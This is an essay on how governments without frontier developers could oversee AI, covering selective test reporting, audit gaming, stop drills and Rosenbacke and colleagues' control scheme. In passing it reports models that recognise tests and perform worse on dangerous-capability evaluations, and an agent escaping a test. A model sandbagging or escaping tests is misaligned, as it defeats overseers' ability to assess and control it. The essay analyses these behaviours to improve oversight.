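Technical insight solves only part of this problem. A delegate needs an expert to know whether a developer can remove a function without damaging the rest of the model, but not to know that her country's hospitals take a month to install updates. The board's rules could let any member put an option on the agenda and require the developer to say what it would cost. If the developer claimed that an option was impossible, the board would want the independent tester to check.

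Missing results are more dangerous because the board may not know to ask for them. Suppose the developer runs the 90% test itself, repeats it whenever a model fails, and reports only a pass. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a single attempt but a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. Each report would be accurate, but a board that believed each model had been tested only once would approve about 456 unsafe models along with the 300 safe ones, and would lose about 0.16 per model.

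Medicine's usual remedy for selective reporting is to register studies in advance, which also helps people who don't understand the science. If AI developers had to register each test before running it, a clerk could compare the register with the published results and ask about any gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that a supervisor record and publish every limit on access, so that exceptions could not grow unnoticed. Neither rule would reveal a test that nobody had thought of.

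A summary can also omit problems because of where the auditor chooses to look. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that publishes overall failure rates with random noise added to protect privacy. The developer can see in advance which figures the auditor will follow up, and can move its safety work away from the others. If the auditor paid little attention to Swahili, for example, the model could get worse in Swahili without anyone falsifying a figure. The auditor could guard against this by choosing some of the follow-up tests at random after the developer has finished its work.

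### Judges and legislators can't build it either

Many people make binding decisions about things they could not make themselves. A legislator can vote on the rules for new medicines without being able to make one, and a judge can decide a patent case without being a chemist. Few people would call their power nominal. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older ways of checking power, including the jury, and write that the right to say no "was never reserved for experts". In Sweden, a council of senior judges says publicly whether a bill is sound before parliament votes on it. The judges give expert advice, but the elected members decide whether the bill passes.

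The critic can reply that these people have access to rival experts. A judge usually hears from both sides, and each side's expert can examine the evidence. Sweden gives patients with a serious diagnosis the right to a second opinion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor wins so many convictions partly because nobody in the example investigates on the defendant's behalf. But an outside expert needs the developer's permission to examine a frontier model. A competing developer's experts have not seen the model either, and their employer may want weak rules for everyone or trouble for a rival.

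This reply seems right about the present. Still, the judge in the patent case may know no more about chemistry than a Kenyan delegate knows about AI, but she can order one side to give its evidence to the other side's expert. A delegate would be in a similar position if he could name and pay an expert, and insist that the expert see the same evidence as the developer's staff. The lack of rival experts is therefore mainly a problem of access and money, and better rules could reduce it.

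Delegation also depends on the experts' track record. Legislators will eventually stop listening to an engineer whose bridges keep falling down. Experts on catastrophic AI risks have little track record, because the events they are trying to prevent have not happened. But if companies have to report smaller failures, such as an agent escaping from a test, governments can still see who predicted them correctly.

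### How much expertise is enough?

A government still needs to tell whether an expert is good or merely confident. The persuasion example gives a rough idea of how accurate an expert must be to help. If a tester is equally accurate with safe and unsafe models, the board's average gain per model is the tester's accuracy minus 0.70, so a tester who is right 80% of the time adds 0.10 and one who is right 70% of the time adds nothing. The numbers depend on the example, but a small, weak institute could similarly cost money without improving any decision.

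This is a reason for countries to share institutes. The Panel suggests national and regional institutes, along with joint doctoral programmes and temporary placements of technical staff with regulators. Many rich countries are also short of technical staff, so they would benefit as well as poorer ones.

Some questions, though, need local people, who may not have to be AI specialists. The Panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and, in a message to a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics, translated the drugs as insecticides. A nurse who speaks both languages could find these mistakes by reading the output, which leading AI researchers who spoke only English could not do.

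The amount of technical skill depends on the task, and people can practise some tasks on models whose weights are public.

| Task | Who could do it | Can they learn on an open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Question the author of a test report | People with some training in statistics and AI | Yes |
| Test for local languages and local kinds of fraud | Nurses, bank investigators and others, with technical help | Yes, but they must repeat the tests on the frontier model |
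| Check the software that protects a confidential test | Security engineers | Mostly, because much of that software is separate from the model |
| Study a model's internal activity | Specialist researchers | Partly, because methods may not carry over to larger models |
| Predict what the next frontier model will be able to do | People with recent experience at the frontier | Hardly |

Open models have practical advantages for training people. A team in Nairobi can keep sensitive data on its own computers and practise examining and changing the weights, and the developer cannot cut off the team's access. But governments that want more open models for this purpose would have to accept that other people will misuse them.

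Practice on weaker models also doesn't fully prepare a team to test stronger ones. According to the Panel, models may recognise when someone is testing them and perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities. A team that has worked only with models too weak to do this could underestimate a stronger model's abilities. Tests of AI agents also require realistic computer environments, which are more expensive to build than a list of questions.

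Outsiders could probably learn the first three tasks in the table without much help from a frontier developer, and a voter would need those most often, so I think the claim that outsiders cannot build expertise is too strong. Keeping experts may be harder than training them. If a testing team in Nairobi became very good, AI companies could offer its members much higher salaries. A regional institute could spread that risk, and regular placements with testers who have access to frontier models would give its staff a reason to stay.

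### Who can say no?

A government can have experts and still lack control. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what was done. These people must be able to act in time to change the outcome, and must have something to lose if they don't act.

Technical insight is most important for detecting a problem, and it also helps with challenging a decision. Stopping a system requires authority and a working off switch. By this definition, the British institute lacked control over the Mythos models despite its expertise. A state that could stop a model but had no way to detect problems would also lack control.

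Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to answer publicly who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must contain four things:

- the name of the person responsible for the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
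- a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

A yearly drill would be a good way to find out whether a foreign government's veto would work. A treaty body could have Kenya's delegate, for example, object to a harmless training run while observers timed how long it took to stop. If the developer's staff did not know whom to call, everyone would learn this before an emergency.

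The same standard separates an evaluator from a supervisor. An evaluator can examine a model and publish a warning. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could also halt actions on a short list: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A laboratory could not dismiss the supervisor or withdraw its funding.

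The time available also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. A similar comparison, between the time experts need and the time they get, would be useful for votes. If Kenya's experts need six weeks to examine a model but receive the evidence two days before the deadline, the delegate's vote is close to nominal however good the experts are.

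These tests have weaknesses, several of which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. Frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is alert or that the laboratory keeps making bad plans. If there are no stops, the supervisor may be timid, or the laboratory may be careful because it expects to be stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge, but a laboratory could inflate that number by proposing something reckless and then agreeing to what it wanted all along.

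A successful drill also doesn't show that anyone will dare to use the stop when doing so would have serious consequences. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A Kenyan delegate who could block an American model would have to consider how the US government might respond on trade or aid. Naming her publicly would make her accountable but also easier to pressure.

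These tests also cannot establish that a stop was justified. The American order against Anthropic had a named signatory, a date and a stop that worked, but no published evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have someone review the reasoning behind serious decisions afterwards, which might have exposed this. Decisions also cannot be reversed when it matters most, because nobody can recall published weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that control over an irreversible decision has to be exercised before the decision is made.

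The evidence for the scheme is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the fifty older mechanisms to illustrate their principles, and they say these examples do not prove that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their scheme also relies on someone else to ensure that a system shuts down when a person orders it to.

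For states without frontier developers, the most serious omission is that the tests don't cover on whose behalf the person says no. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body of five to seven people to judge the laboratories' answers. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. They reserve no seat for countries that depend on other people's models. A laboratory could name its decision-maker, publish its numbers and rehearse its stop every year without giving a hospital in Nairobi any more say.
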